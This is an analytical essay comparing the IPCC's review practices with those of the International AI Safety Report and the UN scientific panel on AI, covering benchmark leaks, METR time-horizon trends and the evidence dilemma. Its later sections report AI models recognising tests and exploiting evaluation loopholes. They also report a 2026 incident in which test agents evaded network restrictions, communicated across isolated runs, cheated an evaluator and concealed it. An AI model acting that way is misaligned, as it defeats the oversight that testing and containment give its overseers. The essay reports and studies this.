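The IPCC admitted in January 2010, almost three years after publication, that the estimate was poorly substantiated and that the authors had not followed its procedures properly. It and the UN then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. That August, the Council judged the process successful overall, but found that the glacier authors had not paid enough attention to reviewers who doubted the claim. It also criticised some authors for expressing high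 confidence in statements with little evidence behind them.

The review process had partly worked, in that people queried the date before publication, but nobody made the authors address the query. Line-by-line approval didn't help because it covered the summary, and the date was in a chapter. The citation did help, because outsiders could follow it to its source and see how little support it gave the date.

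The Council recommended, among other things, that review editors make sure authors respond properly to comments, and that the IPCC set up a small executive committee that could act between its full meetings. In 2011 the IPCC adopted its first formal procedure for handling alleged errors. These changes are sensible, but we can't tell from one famous case how many mistakes remain. Readers were always more likely to recheck a wrong date for the end of the Himalayan glaciers than a slightly wrong figure for crop yields.

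### The dispute over the next reports

Since January 2024, governments have been unable to agree on when the IPCC should publish its next three main reports. The scientists in charge propose to have all three approved by September 2028, in time for a UN summit that November where governments will review progress under the Paris Agreement. Robert Vautard, one of those scientists, told Reuters that approving such a timetable normally takes minutes.

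European countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the reports in time for the summit. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran and Iraq are among the states that would prefer the second and third reports in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth to end without a decision. In December, governments agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed the timetable again, to their next in-person meeting, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). The IPCC plans to hold that meeting in Singapore in March 2027.

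Those who want more time argue that scientists in poorer countries would otherwise have little chance to take part. IPCC work is unpaid, and researchers with few resources struggle to publish their studies in time for the IPCC to consider them. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya, says a fast process would not be inclusive. Opponents point out that many oil producers make the same argument, and the Swedish IPCC editor Lisa Schipper calls it a "stalling tactic" for some countries. The Russian economy ministry says tying the reports to a summit would threaten the IPCC's independence.

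Kenya isn't a major oil exporter, and its complaint deserves an answer whatever Saudi Arabia's motives are. Zambia's proposed answer in Addis Ababa was to keep the 2028 date, space out the reviews so that they don't overlap, and give developing countries more support. UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock* describes another proposal, to pay for two delegates from each developing country instead of one. This could have raised the cost of finishing the reports by up to a quarter. It failed because governments hadn't agreed on the budget or the dates.

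Nearly 120 of the 664 authors have promised in an open letter to keep working promptly. They say an assessment cannot inform decisions that have already been made, and NAPAP's experience supports them. But even a timely report may fail to inform decisions if half the world regards it as somebody else's.

The nearly three-year dispute over the report's date is some evidence of influence, because governments would be unlikely to argue for that long about a report they expected everyone to ignore. It shows that governments believe the reports matter, but it is harder to establish whether the reports change what governments do.

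### What a handful of famous cases can't show

The three detailed cases share a method and many of the same researchers, and *Discerning Experts* covers all three. Oppenheimer had also helped write IPCC reports, which gave him access and knowledge that an outsider would lack, but also a stake in the conclusions. Another team with the same interview notes might have drawn different lessons, as happened when different analysts studied the same survey data on immigration.

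Researchers also choose cases that people have heard of. The ozone assessments are famous because a treaty followed, and NAPAP is famous because it cost half a billion dollars and gave legislators so little. Most assessments don't succeed or fail so visibly. The US National Research Council alone produces up to 200 a year, most of them fairly small, and researchers would learn more about the usual effect of an assessment from a random sample of those than from another book on ozone.

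The hardest problem in measuring influence would remain even with a random sample of assessments, because nobody can observe the same decision made without the assessment. Case studies are best at using interviews and drafts to trace how a number dropped out of a report, but they cannot show what Congress would have done about acid rain without the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program. The Reagan administration might have found another reason to wait, or it might have had to act years earlier because it had no research programme to point to.

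## How the two international AI assessments are made

Readers can see who chose the questions for each AI assessment, who wrote and checked the text, and who could change it at the end. Nobody can yet trace either assessment's effect on a law, the way historians have tried to do with acid rain assessments.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for an evidence base to inform decisions about general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The first edition of the report came out in January 2025, and Bengio and colleagues published the second in February 2026. In their introduction they describe a writing team of over 100 experts, but that number includes advisers. Their list of contributors shows 33 writers working under Bengio as Chair. Nearly all of them work at universities, research institutes and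 think tanks in Europe and North America, and none lists an AI developer as an employer.

Specialists from outside the team read early drafts. A combined draft then went to:

- the Expert Advisory Panel, made up of nominees from 29 listed countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN
- 24 senior advisers, among them the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton
- 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
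- 30 civil society organisations

The nominating countries include China, India and Saudi Arabia but not the United States, although many of the leading AI developers are American.

The Expert Advisory Panel gives technical feedback only, so a government cannot block a sentence through its nominee. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate", and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report, so it is clear who must answer for a mistake. Bengio and colleagues do not mention anyone whose job is to check that the writers have answered their reviewers. IPCC review editors are supposed to do this, and the Himalayan glacier mistake showed why it is needed. Five of the reviewing organisations, including the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Alan Turing Institute, also employ one of the writers, so some of the outside review was not fully external.

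Nine members of the secretariat work at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Quebec institute to which Bengio belongs. The British Crown owns the copyright.

Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" after extensive consultation. They cite in support the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments said that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. But in the same declaration, governments also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness and privacy, which the 2026 edition leaves largely to other assessments.

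The word "emerging" is also open to interpretation. The 2026 edition covers effects on jobs, as well as AI-assisted fraud and sexual imagery, which it describes as well documented. The fact that bias and copyright problems already exist therefore can't be the only reason they were dropped. A narrower report can go deeper, but a different team could have used the same label and still covered bias.

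### The UN Panel

The UN advisory body that proposed the Panel had spent nearly a year mapping gaps in international discussions of AI, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Governments committed to creating a panel in September 2024, and the UN General Assembly established it in August 2025 by adopting Resolution 79/325 without a vote.

Appointing the members caused more open disagreement. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. The United States objected to the Panel's creation and requested a recorded vote, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United Nations record shows that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. About 70 of the 193 member states did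 not take part. The members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029.

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write a report for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. According to the Panel, they held one three-day meeting in person and over 60 meetings online. Three people from the UN University helped with drafting and editing, and nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund contributed money or help in kind. The Panel mentions no outside review before publication. It presents the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests that most of this consultation is still to come.

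On the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the Panel lists seven domains:

- AI science and its likely direction
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

The Panel covers all this in about 40 pages, while Bengio and colleagues use more than 130 for their narrower subject. The Panel often gives a single bullet point to a question that could fill a chapter.

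Negotiators strengthened the exclusion of military AI while drafting the UN General Assembly resolution. A June 2025 draft excluded military uses only from the scope of the resolution itself. The July draft extended the exclusion to the activities of the Panel and the Global Dialogue, and the final resolution kept this wording. The Panel therefore considers how private groups, but not armies, might misuse AI to make biological weapons.

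The Panel also lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. They include jobs, productivity, the effectiveness of governance, and the environmental impact of AI over its whole life cycle, which nobody measures in a standard way. They also include the effects of the AI supply chain, from mining to the disposal of old hardware, and how millions of private conversations with chatbots might together change civic life.

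The Panel says studies show that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed for biological and chemical weapons, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The laboratory trial with novices can't support such a strong claim about expertise.

### Who has the last word

Neither AI assessment requires governments to approve the text, as the IPCC and IPBES do for their summaries.

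| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC and IPBES |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments do | Nominate advisers who comment on a draft | Appoint the authors | Help set the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary |
| Outside review | Specialists, advisers, companies and civil society | None mentioned for the first report | Experts and governments |
| Final say | The Chair | The 40 members | Governments and authors together, for the summary |
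| Time | 13 months between editions | About three months for the first report | Six to seven years (IPCC), about three (IPBES) |

Governments influence the two AI assessments at different points. Bengio's team writes the Safety Report, but governments choose some of the reviewers, so a government that dislikes a draft can send comments through its nominee. At the UN, governments appoint the Panel members who write the assessment and then have no formal role in the text, so they can object only after publication or when the members' terms end.

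Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, recounts for the Council on Foreign Relations how negotiators argued about this arrangement. His bloc wanted governments to be able to give the Panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments eventually adopted a vague resolution that did not explain how the Panel would get its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member states decides rules on matters such as conflicts of interest and report preparation.

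Oweke negotiated for one side, so his account of the other side's position should be read with some caution. The lack of agreed rules is a problem whichever side was right, because members who have to invent their own procedure can change it when it becomes inconvenient.

The two teams treat dissent in nearly the same way. The UN Panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements, and both teams document those in the wider field well. For example, Bengio and colleagues report a study that asked how likely it was that six years of AI progress would soon happen in two. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, compared with 8% for superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records.

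Neither team records its contributors' disagreements on particular findings. Bengio and colleagues say only that contributors "differ on some points", and the Panel's "broad consensus" could mean that 39 of the 40 members accepted a sentence about losing control of AI, or only 25. The Panel could publish short notes of dissent, or the number of members who support each main finding. That would take some courage from members whose governments or employers have strong views, but it would also protect them from blame for sentences they opposed.

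### One study in two reports

Both teams use the same METR study, so readers can compare how they handle its evidence. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task.

The researchers collected 170 tasks in software engineering and research, from quick bug fixes to features that take days to build. They estimated how long each task takes a skilled person and had AI agents attempt the tasks. They fitted a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

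According to Bengio and colleagues, the best systems in 2025 had a 50% time horizon of about 2.5 hours and an 80% time horizon of only 20 to 30 minutes. A time horizon therefore means little without its success rate. It also describes performance on METR's tasks, which leave out many difficulties of real work, such as incomplete information and coordination with others. The estimates are also uncertain because they depend on a limited set of tasks and models.

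This is how much of that information reaches readers in different parts of the two reports:

| Where the finding appears | What readers learn | Success rate | Kind of task | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, list of key developments | Agents "reliably" complete some half-hour tasks | Missing | Programming | Missing |
| Safety Report, key points on 2030 | Systems could complete tasks of several days by 2030 | Missing | Well-scoped software engineering | Missing |
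| Safety Report, main text on 2030 | Half-hour tasks now, with the length doubling every seven months | 80% | Well-specified software engineering | Missing |
| UN Panel, executive summary | Task length doubles every four to seven months | Missing | "Certain software tasks" | Missing |
| UN Panel, chart of the trend | Doubling time falls from 6.6 to 4.6 months | Missing | Software engineering and research | Missing |

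Bengio and colleagues give the 80% success rate and the main caveats in their longer discussion, but on the page that a busy minister is more likely to read, they replace the figure with "reliably". A programmer who failed at one task in five would not usually be called reliable, and Bengio and colleagues write that 80% is probably below the standard that many professions need before they let a system work alone.

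The UN Panel's phrase "four to seven months" probably describes a trend that sped up rather than a margin of error. In the Panel's chart, adapted from the research group Epoch AI, the doubling time is 6.6 months for the earlier period and 4.6 months since October 2024. A reader who takes the range for uncertainty about a steady rate might plan around its middle, when the recent figure is the better guide to the near future. Elsewhere, the Panel cites the study for the statement that measurements show "accelerating AI capabilities", without mentioning software or time horizons.

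A simple projection shows how much these details matter. Suppose the best systems at the end of 2025 had the horizons that Bengio and colleagues report, and growth continued steadily for two years. By the end of 2027 the horizons would be:

| | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 80% success, starting from 30 minutes | 5 hours | 32 hours |
| 50% success, starting from 2.5 hours | 27 hours | 160 hours |

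The results range from most of a working day to four working weeks. A minister who knows neither the success rate nor the doubling time cannot tell which of these results the Panel means when it writes that agents will soon complete tasks of "days or weeks".

By May 2026, two months before the Panel's report, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The Panel's prediction thus extends beyond what METR could measure well at the time. The prediction may still be right, but readers of the summary needed to know about this limit.

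Other findings also changed in the Panel's summary. The main text says that automated chemistry laboratories produced data more than ten times faster. The summary describes this as a tenfold increase in "the speed of materials discovery", but a laboratory can collect ten times as much data without finding ten times as many useful materials. The main text also says that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary omits the reference to the United States and gives the year as 1945 instead of 1940. An outside reviewer comparing the summary with the chapters could have caught both changes.

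### How independent the two assessments are

Officials who find the same conclusion in two international reports may reasonably be more confident in it, but how much more confident they should be depends on how independently the two teams worked.

At least three people have roles in both assessments. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the Safety Report and members of the UN Panel. Other members of the UN Panel may also have served on the Safety Report's advisory panel.

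The UN Panel also uses the Safety Report as a source. References 10 and 21 in its bibliography are both the 2026 Safety Report, listed once from its website and once as a preprint. The Panel cites one or the other seven times, for its statements that the public largely depends on developers' goodwill for assurance of safety, that current governance instruments are fragmented and insufficient, and that policymakers face an evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. METR's study also appears under two numbers, as a web post and as a conference paper.

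The Panel could reasonably cite the Safety Report, which had been through far more review than the Panel could arrange in three months. Checking every original study again would have wasted time. But when the Panel repeats one of the report's findings, readers may mistake the repetition for a second confirmation. The Panel could avoid this by citing the original study wherever there is one. It cites the Safety Report for AI's gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, although the report lists its own sources for those results.

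Companies take part in both assessments but in different roles. Four of the UN Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, whose author doubts that governments can protect the Panel from the industry's influence. Panel members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, including an employer, but the salaries and any shares that members receive from these firms may still influence their judgment.

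Including some industry experts on the Panel makes sense because private firms build most leading models and know things about them that outsiders do not. The four industry experts also cannot outvote the other 36 members. But Bengio and colleagues found a better way to use that knowledge. They let companies comment on the draft, while people from outside those companies decided what to change. When an industry expert writes the text, other members and readers find it harder to separate what the expert knows from what the employer would like.

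Host institutions are another possible influence. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute help to run an assessment that may have to judge the institute's own tests of models. Oweke writes that governments did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the Panel's secretariat and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway, although other agencies provide staff. The Panel also says it starts from the premise that the UN is the "foremost global forum" for transboundary risks of this scale. The premise may be fair, but the Panel does not test it against evidence, and it may have influenced the Panel's favourable remarks about a UN platform for dialogue with AI developers.

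### One assessment or two

In 2024, before the UN created its Panel, researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment proposed separate tracks for international assessment. Scientists would independently assess the risks of advanced AI, while the UN would run a broader and more inclusive process. Governments now have a similar arrangement.

The main argument for having two assessments is that one body would struggle to satisfy every user. The Safety Report's design suits a technical, disputed and fast-changing subject. A small team can agree on a text quickly, a wide range of reviewers can correct it, and no government can delete a finding that embarrasses it. But a government that dislikes the findings can dismiss them as the opinion of scientists working under one man with British support. A country that nominates an adviser has some connection with the report, but much less than it would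 with a seat among the authors.

The UN Panel is harder to dismiss in this way because its members come from all five UN regions and include people from Burkina Faso, China, Russia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. A wider membership may also notice different problems. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture correctly but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. The Panel gives clinical examples of poor performance in Tigrinya, a language spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, where machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. A health minister in the region would probably find these examples more useful than another benchmark score.

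The UN design's breadth makes it hard to examine any subject closely, and the Panel's first report reached governments without the outside checking that the Safety Report received. Despite the Panel's global membership, it did not win the support of the United States, whose companies produce many of the systems it assesses.

Some governments might prefer a single assessment with an approved summary, like the IPCC's. Approval would give them a text they had all accepted, and it need not take years, since the approval session is only a small part of an IPCC cycle. But it would let a few countries delay a report, as the dispute over the IPCC's timetable shows. If METR's horizons kept doubling every seven months, they would grow more than a thousandfold in six years, so even a modest delay could mean that the systems described in the text were obsolete by the time delegates negotiated it.

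Two tracks therefore seem better than one, but they are currently less independent of each other than they could be. The Panel could change this without replacing Bengio. It could give the chapters that overlap with the Safety Report to members who had no part in that report, and ask outsiders to compare its own summary with the original studies. Its next annual report is due for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, which gives it about ten months to prepare instead of three.

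## Late evidence and the choice between acting and waiting

The UN Panel could use the ten months before its next report for outside review, but some of its evidence would go out of date while the reviewers read it. Anyone who assesses a fast-moving subject has this problem, but it is worse with AI because much of the evidence is already late or unreliable when assessors first see it.

### Why the evidence comes late

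Some delay is unavoidable. Firms take time to adopt AI and reorganise their work, and economists can measure the effect on productivity only afterwards, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl point out in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025). Similarly, researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions because developers release models so quickly, according to the second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Attackers may also change their methods before a careful test is ready.

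Evidence also arrives late because AI companies hold much of the information. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that companies design most of the safety tests of their own systems, and that government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share. Companies can also see how people use their products after release, but they have no common standard for publishing this without exposing private conversations. When people download a model and run it themselves, even the developer may learn little about what they do with it.

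The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts an asterisk beside any source that an AI company published and any preprint if at least half its authors work for one. All five sources for its list of ways AI could help someone make a biological weapon have an asterisk. A company might exaggerate such a danger to advertise its model's abilities or play it down to avoid regulation, so readers who see the asterisk know to expect some bias but not in which direction.

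Many studies of AI and biological weapons also lack peer review or independent replication. Assessors can't simply wait for both, because by the time a journal has reviewed a study, the model it tested may no longer be among the best. If they use an unreviewed study, they have to do some of the reviewing themselves, usually without access to the model as the researchers tested it.

### Tests that stop working

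AI researchers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, but these become less informative as models approach full marks. According to the UN Panel, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%, which leaves little room to distinguish a very good model from a better one. Harder tests have other faults. Experts wrote the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam to be difficult for AI, but the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

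Questions can also leak into the data that developers use to train models. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real programming problems. One analysis found that models could reproduce up to 35% of its text word for word, compared with 18% for similar benchmarks. The first Key Update reports this finding, but also lists a score of over 60% on the same benchmark among its highlights. Four months later, OpenAI published an audit concluding that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Leaks had therefore raised the scores while faulty checks lowered them, and nobody could tell from the 60% score which effect was larger.

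Organisers increasingly keep their questions private to prevent leaks. This is sensible, but it makes wrong answers harder for outsiders to find.

Some models can now recognise when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues (2026) report that this has become more common, as has exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory studies, and it remains unclear how much models change their behaviour in ordinary use. Leaked test questions usually make a model look more capable than it is, which customers soon discover. Behaving well only in recognised safety tests is a more serious problem because it makes a model look safer than it is, and people may not find out until after an accident.

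Researchers can build tests that look more like real work, in which an agent has to use software and deal with the results. In the first Key Update, the best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in simulated customer service, 30% in a simulated software firm, and 12% in a test of open-ended errands on the web. These tests cost much more to build than a quiz, and the UN Panel finds that few organisations have invested enough in them. The scores are also a year old, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do today.

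### How fast a finding ages

If a measure doubles every *D* months, a figure that is *L* months old understates the current value by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}$$

For AI agents, the most useful such measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate. The UN Panel's range for its doubling time, four to seven months, gives these factors:

| Age of the figure | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
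|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| 14 months | 11.3 | 4.0 |

The two AI assessments provide a check on the formula. The Safety Report of February 2026 put the best 50% horizon at about 2.5 hours. METR's May estimate was at least 16 hours, more than six times as long. The formula gives a factor of only 1.3 to 1.7 for a report three months old.

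Most of the difference arises because the figure was already old in February. The team had reported a horizon of over two hours for the best systems of August 2025, and nine months of growth from August would multiply that by 2.4 to 4.8. METR also changed its tasks in January 2026. On the new tasks, GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes. Sixteen hours is 4.5 times that, close to what a four-month doubling time would give. The match may be partly luck, since 16 hours is a minimum and METR lowered some recent estimates by up to 20% in March.

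In the UN Panel's report of July 2026, the highest label on the chart of time horizons is four hours. The chart uses Epoch AI data that ended in December 2025, so the data were seven months old on publication. Starting from four hours, the formula gives 8 to 13 hours for July, but METR's estimate had been at least 16 hours since May. In both reports, the formula works fairly well if readers use the faster doubling time and count from the date of the measurement. Readers need that date to do this, but summaries often omit it.

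Bengio's team also had evidence of the faster rate before writing the 2026 report. According to Bengio and colleagues, the horizon grew from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August, which implies a doubling time of at most 4.4 months. The first Key Update reported growth from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, which implies the same. But in February the team based its main projection on a doubling time of seven months. A long average is reasonable when a recent acceleration might not last, but the team should have given the shorter figure beside it.

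The formula does not apply to every number. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 25% in October 2025 and 88% in the UN Panel's report. It can't grow 3.5 times again because the maximum is 100%. The reported starting points also differ. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl put the best score at the beginning of 2025 at about 10%, while the UN Panel gives 19% for January of that year. Different versions of the problems or different test conditions might explain this, but a reader who took one number from each document would calculate the wrong rate of progress.

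Findings about institutions go out of date more slowly than measurements of what AI can do. For example, AI companies will probably still hold most of the test data next year. Assessors can honestly use an old measurement of ability by presenting it as a minimum. The UN Panel does this with a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which agents beat human researchers at tasks of up to two hours. Because models have since improved, the Panel calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". It would not be safe to treat old evidence about safeguards as a minimum, because attackers may since have learned to defeat them.

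### Faster publications, lighter review

Because the full editions of the International AI Safety Report go out of date, Bengio's team publishes short reports called Key Updates between them. The first, on capabilities and risks, came out on 15 October 2025, and the second, on safeguards, came out on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

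The first Key Update was much more current than the first full edition. The content of the first edition was finished in late 2024, so it was about 14 months old when the second edition appeared, and any horizon in it would have been too low by a factor of 4 to 11. The Key Update used figures from August 2025, which were six months old by then, so a horizon based on them would have been too low by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8.

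Fewer people wrote and checked the updates than the full report of 2026. The first update lists 18 writers and the second lists 13, compared with 33 for the full report. The government nominees still gave technical feedback. But the full report acknowledges about 70 informal reviewers by name, while the first update acknowledges five people for comments and the second acknowledges three. The updates also have no list of company and civil society reviewers, although the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) credits four Australian organisations as contributors to the first.

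These differences are easy to miss. The official announcement of the second update describes the Safety Report as involving more than 100 experts, and a busy reader could assume that they all examined the update.

One highlight of the second update would have benefited from another reviewer. It states that "tests show" sophisticated attackers can bypass safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. The chart behind it shows success rates that AI developers reported for one kind of attack, in which someone gives a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. The highlight does not mention that the figures came from the developers.

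In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About ten weeks later, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first short publication, a brief on the incident titled *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which it summarises on the brief's web page. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps.

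The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people can control more capable ones. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), offers two interpretations. The simpler is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards have not kept up with capabilities. The more serious is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The Panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI will stay controllable.

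This single incident proves that agents in a real system can behave this way, which laboratory studies could not, but it does not show how often they do. It is also weak evidence about the agents that ordinary customers use, because the models were taking a test of hacking ability and some of their usual guardrails had been deliberately left out, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The Panel used an independent investigation by METR as well as both companies' disclosures, so it did not have to rely on OpenAI's account of its own failure.

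The brief was published as an "advance unedited version", and the press release seems to have been rushed. One Panel member's quotation repeats a sentence, and Hindustan Times printed it twice. More importantly, the newspaper strengthened one of the Panel's claims. The Panel suggested that AI safety "may be becoming" something that countries have to protect together, and not only a question of how companies are run. The newspaper wrote that it "must no longer be treated merely as a corporate governance issue". It also reported that the UN had called for a comprehensive review of AI, although the Panel made no recommendations and the UN does not approve the Panel's findings.

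Still, the Panel was right to publish quickly. Governments were already discussing the incident, and a brief the following spring would have reached them after they had decided. The Panel promises to post new versions at the same address and keep the old ones listed, so readers can see what it corrects. Speed suits a brief like this, where the facts come from a few documents that a small group can check. It would be riskier for a subject such as employment, where authors must weigh dozens of conflicting studies.

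### The evidence dilemma in numbers

Faster publications shorten the delay but do not remove it, so governments must sometimes decide without good evidence. Both AI assessments call this the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues write that acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Suppose a government can adopt a rule now to prevent a possible harm from AI, or wait a year for research to reveal whether the danger is real. It thinks there is a 20% chance that it is. The rule would cost $1 billion and prevent the harm completely. Without the rule, the harm would cost $10 billion if the danger is real.

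If the government acts now, it pays 1 whatever the truth is. If it never acts, its expected cost is 20% of 10, or 2. If it waits a year, it needs the rule only if the danger turns out to be real, so the expected cost of the rule falls to 0.2. But some share *s* of the harm may fall within that year, at an expected cost of 2*s*. Waiting is therefore cheaper if

$$2s + 0.2 < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad s < 0.4$$

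The government should wait if it expects less than 40% of the harm to fall within the year, and otherwise it should act. With a probability *p*, a rule that costs *C* and a harm that costs *H*, the general condition is

$$s < \frac{(1-p)\,C}{p\,H}$$

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Waiting is cheaper if the first year's share of the harm is below |
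|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| The probability of danger is 10% | 90% |
| The probability of danger is 40% | 15% |
| The harm costs 50 | 8% |
| The probability is 2% and the harm costs 1,000 | 5% |
| Research has only a 50% chance of revealing the truth, and the government acts if it does not | 20% |
| Research wrongly clears one real danger in five | 28% |
| The government can repeal an unnecessary rule after a year, having paid only 0.3 | 12% |
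| A rule made now stops half the harm and nobody can improve it, while one made next year stops all that remains | 90% |

Waiting is hard to justify when a harm is unlikely but enormous. If the harm has a probability of 2% and a cost of 1,000, the government should act if more than 5% of the expected harm falls in the first year. For a disaster that is equally likely at any time in the next ten years, that share is 10%. But this result depends on the 2% estimate. If the true probability is 0.02%, the expected harm is only 0.2, and the rule isn't worth its cost in any year. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore reach opposite conclusions because one thinks the disaster is a hundred times less likely than the other does, and there is seldom enough evidence about AI to show which of them is right.

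Poor research makes waiting less attractive. In the example, a year of study settles the question, but the systems in use a year from now may have time horizons three to eight times as long as today's, so the study may give a reliable answer about outdated systems. Models that can detect when they are being tested also make false reassurance more likely, and if a government waits and is falsely reassured, the full harm occurs.

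The last two rows concern the quality of the rule. If a government can easily repeal it, acting early risks little. Several AI companies took a similarly reversible step in 2025, when they added safeguards to models that they could not prove were dangerous. A company can remove a filter much more easily than a parliament can repeal a law. The best reason to wait is that an early rule might work badly and be impossible to improve.

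UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments that "the cost of waiting is rising", according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. In the example, this means he expects more harm in the next year than in the last one. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which criminals already carry out with AI's help, but less clear for employment, where effects have so far been gradual and a government could still retrain or compensate people later. The minister could therefore sensibly act on cyberattacks now and wait on employment.

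### How much proof to demand

Some researchers think the demand for evidence has become a cause of delay. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that governments that require a high standard of proof before regulating will systematically neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used similar appeals to evidence to postpone regulation. The Reagan administration's delay in acting on acid rain also fits their argument.

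The comparison with tobacco is limited because honest researchers with no stake in the outcome still disagree about several of the worst AI risks. By the mid-1960s, scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the tobacco industry was disputing what they already knew. A minister who asks for better evidence on AI may be stalling, or may be responding to real scientific disagreement. Casper and his co-authors propose that AI regulation should first aim to help people find, study and debate the risks, rather than asking governments to regulate on suspicion. They list 15 goals for regulation of this kind.

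Others fear that governments will regulate too soon. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that if AI develops more like earlier technologies, drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence could make society less safe, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. They prefer to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, which helps under most scenarios. The European Union's AI Act illustrates a milder version of the problem. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI, and legislators had to add them before they passed the law in 2024. They could do so because the law was still a draft, and the correction would have been slower once it was in force.

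Some of the most vocal opponents of slowing AI development have money at stake. Hindustan Times describes Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, as the most vocal critic of such proposals. Neither his financial stake nor the AI companies' interest in favorable rules makes his criticism or their warnings false.

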